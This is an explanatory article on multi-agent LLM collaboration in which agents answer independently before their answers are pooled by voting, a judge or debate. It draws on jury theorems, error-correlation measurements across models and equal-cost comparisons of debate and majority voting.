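# Separate-then-together collaboration among LLM agents: independent reasoning, then aggregation and ranking

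## What is separate-then-together collaboration?

In separate-then-together collaboration, several AI agents first work on the same problem alone, without seeing what the others write. Once all of them have finished, a program or another model combines their work. It may count votes, pick one answer, write a new answer from several, or share the answers among the agents for discussion. The main alternative is open discussion, in which the agents read each other's messages from the start. *Empirical Cumulative Distribution Function Clustering for LLM-based Agent System Analysis* (2026) lists working separately first as a typical approach to question answering with agents.

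### Agents, orchestrators, and why two runs differ

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text. Given some words, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one); the software around it picks a token, appends it and repeats. An agent is one running instance of such a model with its own conversation history, and often with tools such as web search. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a study from Google and MIT, write the agent's work as a loop. At step $t$ the model takes in the history $h_t$ and produces an action $a_t$, say a search. The search results come back as an observation $o_t$, and the software appends both to the history:

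$$h_{t+1} = h_t \oplus (a_t, o_t).$$

Apart from what the model learned in training, the agent has only this history to work from. "What an agent can see" therefore means the text that the software has put into that agent's history. Another agent's answer cannot influence the agent unless it enters that history.

Two agents with identical histories will still often give different answers. The software normally draws the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, instead of always taking the likeliest. One setting, the temperature, makes unlikely tokens more or less likely to come up; another, nucleus sampling, limits the draw to the most probable tokens. A single different word early on changes the text that every later word continues, so two runs can drift a long way apart. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, reduce all this to a small model. An agent has a weight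 $w_k$ for each possible answer $k$. It draws a set of probabilities around those weights and then draws an answer from them, which on average comes to

$$P(\text{answer} = k) = \frac{w_k}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

An agent that puts a weight of 5 on the right answer and a total weight of 5 on the wrong ones gets the question right half the time. This greatly simplifies a language model, but it keeps the feature that matters for pooling, which is that each answer is a random draw and asking again gives another.

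The orchestrator is the program or model that assigns the task to the agents and produces the final output from their work. It can be ten lines of code that count votes, or an LLM that reads everything the agents wrote. In Kim and colleagues' scheme, it determines how to combine the agents' outputs, whether it may overrule an agent, whether memory carries over between rounds, and when to stop. Each agent gives the orchestrator a candidate, which is that agent's answer to the shared task before any pooling. A trace is the full record of the reasoning steps, tool calls and results behind a candidate. Systems differ a lot in how much of the trace they pass on. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026), each agent outputs its reasoning trace and a final answer. In the ensemble in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop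 Reasoning* (2026), workers are told to "return only the final answer", so the judge has only those answers to choose from.

### Three arrangements, one question

*Persona-based Multi-Agent Collaboration for Brainstorming* (Straub, Khan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Meta in which two agents with different assigned professions, such as a doctor and a virtual-reality engineer, take turns adding ideas to a whiteboard. Its three modes differ in the history each agent receives. In the separate mode, the software filters the history so that each agent receives only its own earlier ideas. In the together mode, both agents receive the whole conversation. The separate-then-together mode runs ten separate turns followed by twenty together. Every mode has thirty turns, so the amount of work is the same.

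The same three arrangements apply to a question with a right answer. Suppose we ask five copies of one model which planet is closest to Earth, averaged over time. The options are (A) Venus, (B) Mars, (C) Mercury and (D) Jupiter. The answer is Mercury. Venus comes closer to Earth than any other planet does, but it also spends long stretches on the far side of the Sun, farther away than Mercury ever gets. Suppose also that the model, asked alone, answers Mercury somewhat more often than Venus.

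When the agents run separately, each gets only the question. Agents 1 and 4 answer Venus, and agents 2, 3 and 5 answer Mercury. If the process stops there, the user has to sort out the disagreement. The "independent" layout that Kim and colleagues test does little more than this, because its aggregator joins the agents' outputs together without comparing them or taking a vote. A poor score for this layout therefore doesn't show that majority voting performs poorly.

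Suppose the five agents answer in turn instead, each reading the earlier messages. Agent 1 answers Venus and argues from the sizes of the orbits. Agent 2 would have answered Mercury alone, but after reading a fluent argument for Venus, it may well agree. By agent 5's turn, the history may hold four messages in favour of Venus. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in discussions among three agents running on Llama 3 models (8B and 70B), where later agents often just improved the first agent's answer and proposed nothing of their own. If agent 2 had gone first, the same five agents might have settled on Mercury. In either case, the result is closer to one answer revised four times than to five independent answers.

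Separate-then-together collaboration begins with the same separate step, which yields the same five candidates: Venus, Mercury, Mercury, Venus, Mercury. A majority vote then pools these answers and returns Mercury, three to two. No agent receives the others' text or has to change its answer. The vote would have been wrong if three of the five agents had happened to answer Venus.

### Debate usually starts apart too

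It is tempting to file multi-agent debate under "together". The standard version, though, opens with an independent round. As Choi and colleagues lay it out, each agent $i$ answers the question $x$ alone, giving $y_{i,0}$. In every later round it receives the previous round's answers from a set of agents $\mathcal{N}(i)$, its own included, and answers again. After $T$ rounds there is a vote:

$$y_{i,t} = \mathcal{D}\big(x;\ \{y_{j,t-1} : j \in \mathcal{N}(i)\}\big), \qquad y_T = \mathcal{V}(y_{1,T}, \dots, y_{N,T}).$$

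Here $\mathcal{D}$ is one round of debate and $\mathcal{V}$ is the vote. When $T = 0$, there is no debate, and the method is a majority vote over independent answers. Both methods begin with agents answering independently, but debate also has them communicate and generate more answers. Five agents generate five answers for a majority vote, and two rounds of debate bring the total to fifteen.

The prompts for such a debate are short. In *UMAS* (2026), the opening prompt contains the question and a request to state the answer at the end. The update prompt adds the other agents' responses and the instruction to "use these opinions carefully as additional advice", and the last prompt asks for a final answer reasoned from all the solutions. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) sets stricter limits on what agents see from each other. In round 1, an agent sees no text from its peers. From round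 2, it sees its own previous reasoning and that of its neighbours, but never the stance labels or confidence levels that the agents declared. The paper also generates round 1 only once and reuses it for every run, including a solo run, so that all comparisons start from the same text.

In some debates, agents see others' answers before giving their own. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) compares two set-ups for debating moral dilemmas. In the synchronous one, all models give a first verdict at the same time and read each other's only afterwards. In the round-robin one, they answer in sequence, and the $n$th model in a round sees the $n-1$ verdicts before it. With five agents, only the first would answer without seeing another verdict, which is the "together" case of the planet question. Both set-ups end when the models agree or after four rounds. Kaesberg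 and colleagues' default discussion also goes by turns, and one of their proposed repairs, All-Agents Drafting, adds an independent first round. Because all of these set-ups are called debate, it is useful to look at the debate protocol, which is the set of rules for which agent reads what, in what order, for how many rounds, and how the discussion ends.

Separate-then-together methods share the independent round and differ in what comes after it. In the earlier example, three of the five candidates answered Mercury and two answered Venus. The orchestrator can take a vote, which takes almost no computation. It can also give the candidates to a judge, a model that returns one of them unchanged. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, the judge is told to pick the best answer or, if all are wrong, the closest one. A judge can pick a correct answer that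 only one agent gave, but a bad judge can also overrule a correct majority. A third option is to ask for a synthesis, a new answer written from several candidates. This adds little for a multiple-choice question, but it would help with an open version of the planet question. The best reply would say that Mercury is closest on average and Venus is closest at its nearest approach, and no single candidate might include both facts.

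The agents can also discuss their answers. Each agent reads the other four answers and tries again. Agents 1 and 4 might drop Venus after reading about the far side of the Sun, and agents 3 and 5 might drop Mercury. (On the small open models that Choi and colleagues mainly tested, the vote alone accounted for most of the gain that people credit to debate.) The discussion also needs a rule for ending, which raises the earlier choices again. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) sorts these rules into consensus, voting and judge. Kaesberg and colleagues tried three definitions of consensus, which required more than half of the agents to agree, more than two thirds, or all of them.

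### Where the idea comes from

People who study committees worked out versions of this decades before language models. Two are well known.

Delbecq and Van de Ven designed the nominal group technique, which *How to use the nominal group and Delphi techniques* (McMillan, King and Tully, 2016) divides into silent generation, round robin, clarification and voting. Dunham's users' guide, *Nominal Group Technique* (1998), which draws on a 1975 book by the inventors and Gustafson, explains the purpose of each step. Members first write down ideas in silence, which gives them time to think, prevents status, conformity and interruptions from influencing them, and stops the group from fixing on a few ideas too early. They then take turns presenting one idea each, while the leader records the ideas on a flip chart and allows no debate. This gets everyone to contribute and separates the ideas from the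 people who proposed them. The group next discusses the ideas one at a time, mostly to clear up misunderstandings. Finally, each member privately picks five items and gives them from one to five points, and the leader adds up the points.

In the Delphi method the members need not meet at all. Dalkey and Helmer introduced its central step, repeated questioning with controlled feedback, at the RAND Corporation in 1953. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, give its aim as the most reliable consensus of opinion from a group of experts. The experts fill in questionnaires, receive a summary of the group's answers, and answer again. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, matches three features to three faults of face-to-face meetings:

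- Anonymity reduces the pull of dominant individuals. The person who talks most sways the group, and Dalkey notes that talking a lot has very little to do with knowing a lot.
- Controlled feedback between rounds cuts out "noise", by which he means talk that serves personal or group interests instead of the problem.
- A statistical result, usually the median, eases the pressure to conform, since nobody has to agree with anybody and every opinion still counts.

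Dalkey also tested it. Ten graduate students, in two groups of five, answered twenty almanac questions, such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965, half of them by discussion and half by anonymous questionnaire. The questionnaire median was more accurate on thirteen questions and the discussion consensus on seven, a difference Dalkey acknowledges is not statistically significant by itself. A second experiment, with 23 people, gave less clear results. Anonymous feedback made the group median better on eight questions and worse on four, while discussion in small groups afterwards made it better on nine and worse on eight. From these results and a separate study by Campbell, he concluded that discussion more often than not makes group estimates worse. That seems a fair reading of limited data on students' numerical guesses, and he asked for more experiments himself.

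Builders of agent systems have drawn on both methods. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), LLM agents play both the expert panel and the mediator, who returns summary statistics and the main arguments for higher and lower estimates without saying which expert held which view. *MDTeamGPT* (2025), which presents a simulated hospital team of specialist agents, cites the nominal group technique as a model for structured discussion. The methods are less suited to groups made up of copies of one model. They were designed to protect a group from its loud members and bosses, and they assume that members know different things. Copies of one model have no boss, and they all have the same knowledge.

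### Systems in use

By the summer of 2025, several companies were selling products that run agents or lines of reasoning in parallel. Anthropic described its research feature in a June 2025 engineering post, "How we built our multi-agent research system". A lead agent plans the work and starts several subagents, which search at the same time, each with its own history. The lead agent then writes the report from their findings. The subagents work separately before the synthesis, but they take different parts of the question, so this is closer to division of labour than to several attempts at one problem. Anthropic reported that multi-agent systems use about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, a figure that Kim and colleagues also cite. xAI announced Grok 4 Heavy in July 2025 as a version of its model that considers several hypotheses at once. Google's August 2025 announcement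 of Deep Think for Gemini 2.5 described a model that generates many ideas in parallel and may revise or combine them before it answers, so it falls somewhere between separate and joint work.

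## Why can several independent answers beat one, and when do they fail together?

The five agents in the planet question chose Mercury by a single vote. To see how often such a vote comes out right, suppose that each agent, working alone, answers Mercury with probability 0.6 and Venus otherwise. The vote is right when three, four or all five agents answer Mercury:

$$\binom{5}{3}0.6^3\,0.4^2 + \binom{5}{4}0.6^4\,0.4 + 0.6^5 = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683.$$

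If five agents are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 68% of the time. The vote is more accurate, although no agent has improved, because it fails only when at least three agents are wrong on the same question.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the general result in 1785. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), a group chooses between two alternatives by majority vote. The members vote independently, and each is right with the same probability $p$, which is above one half. For odd group sizes, the probability of a correct majority then rises with size and approaches 1. With $p = 0.6$, nine agents reach 73%, twenty-five reach 85% and a hundred and one reach 98%. The probability approaches 1 because the share of correct votes gets closer to 60% as the group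 grows, and any share above half wins.

By the same argument, majority voting lowers accuracy when $p$ is below one half. Five agents that are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 32% of the time, and nine produce one only 27% of the time. An orchestrator usually can't tell whether $p$ is above or below one half for a given question, and therefore whether voting will help.

### More than two possible answers

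Most questions put to agents have more than two possible answers, which makes the condition easier to meet. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, proved a jury theorem for plurality voting, in which the most frequent answer wins even without a majority. Each voter only has to choose the right option with a higher probability than any single wrong one. In one example, a voter picks among four options with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the first being correct. This voter is wrong 60% of the time, yet List and Goodin calculate that the right option wins outright in 51% of votes with 11 voters, 77% with 51 and 87% with 101. Voting helps here because the errors are spread across different wrong answers, whereas in the two-option case the same 40% accuracy made voting harmful.

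The margin matters a lot, though. If each voter picks the right option with probability 0.26 and the other three with probabilities 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24, the right answer wins outright only 30% of the time with 101 voters, and only 48% of the time even with 1,001.

Choi and colleagues, whose small model of an agent appeared earlier, derive a guarantee for language-model agents from the same margin. Write $K$ for the number of possible answers, $N$ for the number of agents, and $\Delta$ for the gap between the probability of the right answer and that of the most likely wrong one. If $N > K/\Delta^2$, then

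$$P(\text{vote wrong}) \ \le\ e^{-\left(\Delta\sqrt{N/K}\,-\,1\right)^{2}}.$$

The theorem applies only when $N > K/\Delta^2$, which is $4/0.04 = 100$ for four options and a margin of 0.2. At 101 agents the guaranteed success rate is about 0.0025%, and raising it to 95% takes 746 agents. The actual probabilities are far higher. In List and Goodin's table, with four options and the same margin (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1), the right answer wins 71% of the time with 11 voters, 94% with 51 and 99% with 101. The bound is correct but informative only for large groups, so it can't help anyone choose between three agents and seven. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that real systems run few agents, and add a sharper version for any $N$ in an appendix.

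Their experiments are more informative about small teams. On simple arithmetic, a single copy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, was 81% accurate, and five copies voting were 99% accurate. On professional medicine questions, voting raised accuracy only from 78.7% to 79.4%. If each agent had been right 78.7% of the time on every question, independently of the others, the formula above would put the vote's accuracy at 93% or better. At least one of the theorem's assumptions therefore fails badly for medicine but not for arithmetic.

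### Agents that share their mistakes

The votes in a separate-then-together system are not independent, even though the agents never see each other's answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls it a tempting mistake to infer independence from a lack of contact. Two votes can be correlated because something else influences both voters, such as the same misleading witness in a trial. Copies of one model share their training data, weights, prompt and question. If the training data contains many sentences that call Venus our closest neighbour, those sentences affect all five agents.

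A simple model shows what this costs. Let each agent be right 60% of the time as before, but suppose that on half of all occasions the agents share one draw, so that they all give the same answer, right or wrong. On the other half they answer independently. Five agents now get

$$0.5 \times 0.60 + 0.5 \times 0.683 = 0.641,$$

or 64%, down from 68%. Adding agents helps only on the independent half, where the vote can climb towards 100%. On the shared half it stays at 60% whatever the size of the team. The ceiling is therefore $0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 1 = 80\%$, and no number of agents passes it.

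If all agents are right on the same 30% of questions, all are wrong on another 20%, and each has an independent 60% chance of being right on the remaining 50%, no vote can recover the 20%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a later jury theorem with a similar result. When some questions mislead most voters, the reliability of large groups converges to a value below 1, and the shortfall is determined by how common such questions are.

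Statisticians measure the overlap with a correlation $r$ between two agents' being right, which is 0 when one agent's success has no bearing on the other's and 1 when they always succeed and fail together. (Error correlation is the same number.) In the half-shared model $r$ is exactly 0.5. The share of correct votes among $n$ agents then has variance

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl(1 + (n-1)r\bigr).$$

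With $r = 0$ this shrinks to nothing as $n$ grows, which is what drives Condorcet's result. With $r$ above zero, as *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* points out, it never falls below $p(1-p)r$. Dividing $n$ by the extra factor gives the effective number of votes, a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish introduced for survey samples:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}.$$

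This is the number of independent agents whose vote share would have the same variance. At $r = 0.5$, five agents are equivalent to 1.67 independent agents, and adding more agents raises that number toward a limit of $1/r = 2$. At $r = 0.8$, the limit is 1.25.

The effective number of agents does not determine how accurate the vote will be. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) estimates vote accuracy from $n_{\text{eff}}$ with a bell-curve approximation. For agents at 60% and $r = 0.5$, that approximation puts the ceiling on vote accuracy at 61%, against 80% in the half-shared model. Individual accuracy and pairwise correlation are the same in both, but they differ in how errors fall across larger groups of agents, which a pairwise number can't capture. Correlation can also make a small team worse than a single agent. *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury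 Theorem* (Kaniovski, 2008) gives a formula for the case where all the dependence is between pairs, and at these values three voters are right 57.6% of the time, compared with 62.4% in the half-shared model. In Kaniovski's formula, adding more voters eventually becomes beneficial again.

According to Kaniovski's summary of Krishna Ladha's 1992 work on the general question, both parts of Condorcet's theorem still hold when votes are positively correlated, as long as the average correlation between voters stays below a limit. This limit is lower for larger juries. The half-shared agents have the same correlation however many there are, so a large enough group of them will exceed the limit.

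### How correlated are language models?

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, measured this for copies of one model. They ran 13 open models of 3 to 20 billion parameters in teams of up to 30 on mathematics, general knowledge and science questions. Their starting point is that two runs of one model on one question really are independent draws. The correlation appears only when we look across questions, because the model finds some much easier than others. If $p_k$ is the model's chance of getting question $k$ right and $\bar p$ is its average,

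$$r = \frac{\operatorname{Var}_k(p_k)}{\bar p(1-\bar p)}.$$

Voting works very well when a model has a 60% chance of getting each question right (correlation $r = 0$), but does nothing when the model always gets the same 60% right and the others wrong ($r = 1$). The models in the study were much closer to the second case, with correlations from 0.53 to 0.97 and a mean of 0.78. Going from two agents to thirty improved the vote by 0.3 to 1.3 points, depending on the benchmark.

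Those numbers are probably pessimistic. The prompt asked for the answer first and a short rationale after it, so most models chose an answer before reasoning. Two of the models, gpt-oss-20b and a distilled version of DeepSeek's R1, reason first regardless of the prompt. Their average correlation was 0.66, against 0.81 for the others, and using thirty agents instead of one improved their results by 7.2 and 2.8 points. No other model gained more than a point. Reasoning first gives the sampled answers more chances to differ, which is probably also why voting helped so much on arithmetic in Choi and colleagues' work.

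The hope with different models is that they make different mistakes. They do, up to a point. Five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from five developers had an average correlation of 0.54 with each other in Fortuna and Bertalanič's data, while each one's correlation with copies of itself averaged 0.78. The mixture takes five agents from about 1.2 effective votes to about 1.6. The best five-model pool that they could assemble had a correlation of 0.37 and two effective votes. (In both cases the vote still fell short of the team's strongest member.)

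Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found much the same with bigger models. Nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Their answers were scored against the majority label of 100 human annotators. The mean correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The panel scored 72.0% and its best single member 71.8%, while simulated independent judges with the same error rates scored about 94%. The simulation already allowed for some items being harder than others, as measured by how much the human annotators disagreed, but this explained only 7% of the gap,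 so the items that the models get wrong together are evidently not the ones that people disagree about.

Errors were only slightly more correlated between models from the same company (about 0.44) than between models from different companies (0.39). Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation at 0.60.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both are wrong, across more than 350 models. The rate was 60% for 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, where random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. It was 42% for 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options and random choice would give 13%. This kind of agreement is especially damaging to a plurality vote,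 since List and Goodin's voters can succeed with 40% accuracy only because their errors are spread across the wrong options. Models that shared a developer or architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even after allowing for who built them. One pair, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, chose the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, with no publicly stated connection between them.

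The figures are even higher on other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds error correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier work. Part of that correlation must come from how it is measured, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is off in the same direction. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek made calls on stocks, with a correlation of 0.96 between them. If the models had voted independently, the majority would have been right 64.9% of the time. It was right 59.9% of the time, about as often as one of the models alone, so the three together counted for only 1.03 independent votes.

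Raising the sampling temperature makes runs differ more but doesn't necessarily make their vote more accurate. When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised the temperature of Qwen2.5-7B from 0.2 to 1.0, the correlation fell, but the vote's accuracy stayed the same and the additional variety went into more kinds of wrong answer. With enough agents, a vote returns the model's most frequent answer, and a higher temperature flattens the distribution of answers but usually doesn't change which one is most frequent. When Kohli raised the temperature of all nine judges from 0 to 0.5, the effective number of votes barely changed, from 2.18 to 2.17. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised their correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. This seems to conflict with the finding that models that reason first correlate less with themselves, but that finding concerns copies of one model, while the judges are different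 models that may all follow the same plausible line of argument. Still, the two results are reason enough not to assume that step-by-step reasoning reduces correlation in general.

Shared errors also limit the gains from averaging numerical estimates. Dalkey's questionnaires used the median of a group's guesses so that guesses that were too high would offset guesses that were too low. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested this on Fermi problems, which ask for rough orders of magnitude. Copies of one model tend to be off by the same amount in the same direction, and these shared biases made up 87% of the squared error. Averaging thirty agents raised the share of estimates within a factor of ten of the truth only from 31.6% to 33.4%. Mixing models helped much more here than on the other questions. Combining the same five small models from different developers gave an error 26% lower than the average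 member's, and also beat the best member. Some of the benchmark's reference answers are absurd, but copies of one model gained almost as little after the researchers removed the suspect items.

### The best candidate and the winning candidate

A majority vote can fail even when the right answer is among the candidates. Oracle accuracy is the share of questions on which at least one candidate is correct, which is the accuracy a perfect judge would reach by choosing among them. If five independent agents are each right on 60% of questions, oracle accuracy is $1 - 0.4^5$, or 99%, while the majority vote is right on 68%. If each agent is right on 40% of questions, oracle accuracy is 92% and the vote is right on 32%.

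Shared errors also lower the oracle's accuracy. In the half-shared model, neither the oracle nor the vote can exceed 80%, because no agent has the right answer on a fifth of the questions. The oracle reaches that ceiling with only a few agents, while the vote needs a hundred to come close.

| Agents | Vote, independent | Oracle, independent | Vote, half shared | Oracle, half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
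| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 94% | 62% | 77% |
| 5 | 68% | 99% | 64% | 79% |
| 9 | 73% | over 99.9% | 67% | 80% |
| 25 | 85% | over 99.9% | 72% | 80% |
| 101 | 98% | over 99.9% | 79% | 80% |

Fortuna and Bertalanič found this gap in practice. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, a single agent was right 34% of the time, while at least one of thirty agents was right on 54% of problems (the oracle score). The thirty-agent vote scored about the same as the single agent. Across their five benchmarks, the oracle scored 5 to 20 points higher than the vote.

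Oracle accuracy is a poor measure of ability, particularly on multiple-choice questions. Five agents guessing at random among four options include the right one 76% of the time. Oracle accuracy is useful as an upper limit on what selecting from these candidates can achieve. *When Agents Disagree* (Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev, 2026) defines the corresponding gap between a team's best candidate and its average one as exploitable diversity, which helps only if the selection method is good enough.

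### How many agents to run, and when to stop

Even when agents are fully independent, each added pair improves accuracy less than the one before, though it costs the same. If each agent is 60% accurate, going from one agent to three adds 4.8 percentage points, and the next three pairs add 3.5, 2.8 and 2.3. Returns diminish faster when agents are correlated. Kohli's nine judges were worth 2.18 effective votes, of which the first five supplied 1.96. For copies of the open models, at the mean correlation of 0.78, five agents are worth 1.21 effective votes and no number of agents is worth more than 1.28.

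Three to five copies of one model is therefore a sensible default, and I can't find a case in these measurements for thirty.

The default changes if the model reasons before it answers and its runs often disagree, because more votes can then still improve accuracy. A builder can check this with a small test, running the model several times on questions with known answers. In Kohli's data, the effective number of votes settled after about 200 items. Fortuna and Bertalanič used recorded answers to predict the vote's accuracy at every team size, with an average error of half a point.

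The number of agents can vary by question. Suppose up to five agents vote, running one after another. Once three have given the same answer, the other two can't change the result, so the orchestrator can stop without losing accuracy. With two possible answers, this takes 4.1 agents on average instead of 5 if each agent is right 60% of the time, and 3.3 on an easy question where each is right 90% of the time. However, running agents in sequence takes longer than running them at once.

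A looser rule plans for more votes, say nine, but stops if the first three agree, treating agreement as a sign of correctness. If agents choose independently between two answers and are each right 60% of the time, three that agree are right 77% of the time. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) measured how often three agreeing samples were right on 300 questions from MuSiQue, a benchmark whose questions require several linked facts. Llama 3.1 8B gave the same answer three times on 127 questions and was right on 52% of them. Ministral 3 8B did so on 98 and was right on 74%. When all three answers differed, the vote was right only 16% of the time for Llama and 19% for Ministral. Agreement is therefore evidence of correctness, but much weaker evidence than it looks, and this is also true of mixed panels. When all nine of Kohli's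 judges gave the same label, they were wrong 9% of the time, against roughly 0.02% for independent judges.

Even so, stopping early probably reduces accuracy only slightly, because when three copies of a model agree on a wrong answer, a fourth and fifth will most likely repeat it. The danger is that the orchestrator will pass the answer on as well supported because all three agents gave it. For Llama on MuSiQue, such a unanimous answer is about as likely to be wrong as right.

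## Does discussion beat a vote among independent answers at equal cost?

In tests at roughly equal cost, discussion has mostly tied with a vote among independent answers or done slightly worse. A few results favor discussion, and almost all of the evidence comes from small open models. The main reason to let agents talk is that a vote can't correct a mistake most of them make, while discussion might, if one agent's reasoning shows the others where theirs went wrong.

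### The claim and the first doubts

Yilun Du and colleagues argued for discussion in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023). In their protocol, which became the standard one, agents first answer independently, then read one another's answers and revise their own in later rounds. The paper reported clear gains over a single agent with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on arithmetic, factual questions and writing biographies.

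Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Bounds of LLM Reasoning*, ran the same kind of debate with GPT-3.5 on commonsense questions, school math problems and logical deductions. With only the question in the prompt, a single agent averaged 67.4% and three debating agents 71.7%. On the math problems alone, debate raised accuracy from 69% to 78%. When they added a worked example to every agent's prompt, the single agent rose to 75.6% and the three debaters to 73.9%. Six debaters did worse than three, with or without the example. For this model, a worked example raised accuracy more than debate did and used far fewer tokens.

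Two of the three test sets had only 100 questions, so the gap between 75.6% and 73.9% could easily be noise. The comparison also didn't include a vote among several agents with the better prompt, which might have been harder for debate to beat. *Should We Be Going MAD?* (Smit et al., 2024) compares multi-agent debate (MAD) strategies with self-consistency, a vote that samples several answers from one model and takes the most frequent. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), which presents a method for auditing such comparisons, uses 28 debate results from Smit et al.'s tables. On average, debate was level with a single answer and 2.1 points behind the vote. It beat the vote in about a fifth of the comparisons.

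### What equal cost means

Three agents that debate for three rounds write nine answers. If a researcher compares them with one agent's single answer, two things change at once: the agents communicate, and they make nine attempts instead of one. Nine attempts help even when nobody communicates. The fair rival is therefore nine independent answers and a vote. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found 123 published cases in which a multi-agent system beat a single answer and the same study also reported a vote over several answers. In 53 of them, the lead disappeared against the vote. (Most of those 53 leads had been small enough to be noise in the first place.)

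Nine against nine matches the number of answers generated, but it doesn't match the number of tokens, because debaters also have to read. Suppose $K$ agents debate for $T$ rounds, a question takes $c$ tokens and an answer takes $\ell$. If each agent reads only what the others wrote in the previous round, the debate costs

$$KT(c+\ell) + (T-1)\,K(K-1)\,\ell$$

tokens. The first part covers the questions and the answers, and the second covers the reading. One independent answer costs $c+\ell$ tokens, so for the same total an orchestrator could buy

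$$k = KT + (T-1)\,K(K-1)\,\frac{\ell}{c+\ell}$$

independent answers. With three agents, three rounds, a 200-token question and 800-token answers, $k$ is 18.6. If every message from every earlier round stays in view, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's version of the formula gives 30.6. The tokens of a nine-answer debate would then pay for a vote of thirty.

Measuring cost by the number of answers favors debate, because it ignores the tokens that agents read. Counting all tokens equally probably overstates debate's cost, because providers usually charge less for tokens a model reads than for tokens it writes. The choice of measure affects the bill more than the accuracy. Copies of one model tend to repeat each other's mistakes, so a vote among thirty answers is seldom much better than a vote among nine.

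Debate and voting rarely use exactly the same amount of compute, but a fair comparison doesn't require it. Under the rule in *PACE*, a study can show that debate helps if it beats a vote that used at least as much compute, and that it doesn't help if a vote that used no more does as well. Many papers compare debate only with a vote over the first-round answers, which uses less compute. If that vote ties with the debate, the extra rounds added nothing, but if the debate wins, we still don't know whether a larger vote would have caught up.

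### Five agents, seven benchmarks

Choi and colleagues ran this kind of test with five copies of a model. Their seven benchmarks cover arithmetic, school math, professional medicine, formal logic, commonsense questions, completing everyday scenes, and predicting which of two chatbot replies a person preferred. They tried three layouts. In the decentralised layout every agent reads all the others, in the sparse layout each agent reads only some of them, and in the centralised layout a central agent combines the responses into an updated one. Each debate ran for two, three or five rounds.

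| Average accuracy over seven benchmarks | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 72.05% | 62.03% |
| Decentralised debate, 2 rounds | 73.77% | 69.29% |
| Decentralised debate, 5 rounds | 70.50% | 67.61% |
| Sparse debate, 2 rounds | 73.30% | 69.90% |
| Centralised debate, 2 rounds | 65.51% | 60.94% |
| Vote over the five first answers | 76.91% | 72.42% |

The vote uses a third as many answers as a two-round debate, yet it has the best average for both models. Decentralised debate got worse with more rounds, and centralised debate did worse than a single agent.

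However, the vote's lead in the Qwen average depends on arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the two-round decentralised debate scored 76%, below even a single agent. Over the other six benchmarks, the vote averages 73.2% and the debate 73.4%. The debate was one to three points ahead on medicine, formal logic, commonsense questions and reply preferences. It used three times as many answers as the vote, so a larger vote might have closed those gaps, but we can't tell from this experiment. For Llama, the vote still leads by more than two points without arithmetic.

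Choi and colleagues also tried a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, on two of the benchmarks. On school math, a single agent scored 75.7%, the best debate 94.0% and the vote 94.3%. On scene completion, the best debates and the vote both scored 86.7%. When they gave the small Qwen agents different professions, such as doctor, psychologist and programmer, debate did better than the vote on medicine (84.2% against 82.4%) and worse on school math (89.0% against 93.7%).

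Two attempts to fix the debate each raised the Qwen average to about 76%, almost what the vote achieves without debate. In one, an agent keeps its answer if it matches the previous round's majority. In the other, each agent adopts the majority answer 30% of the time.

### Twenty-three models against a vote of nine

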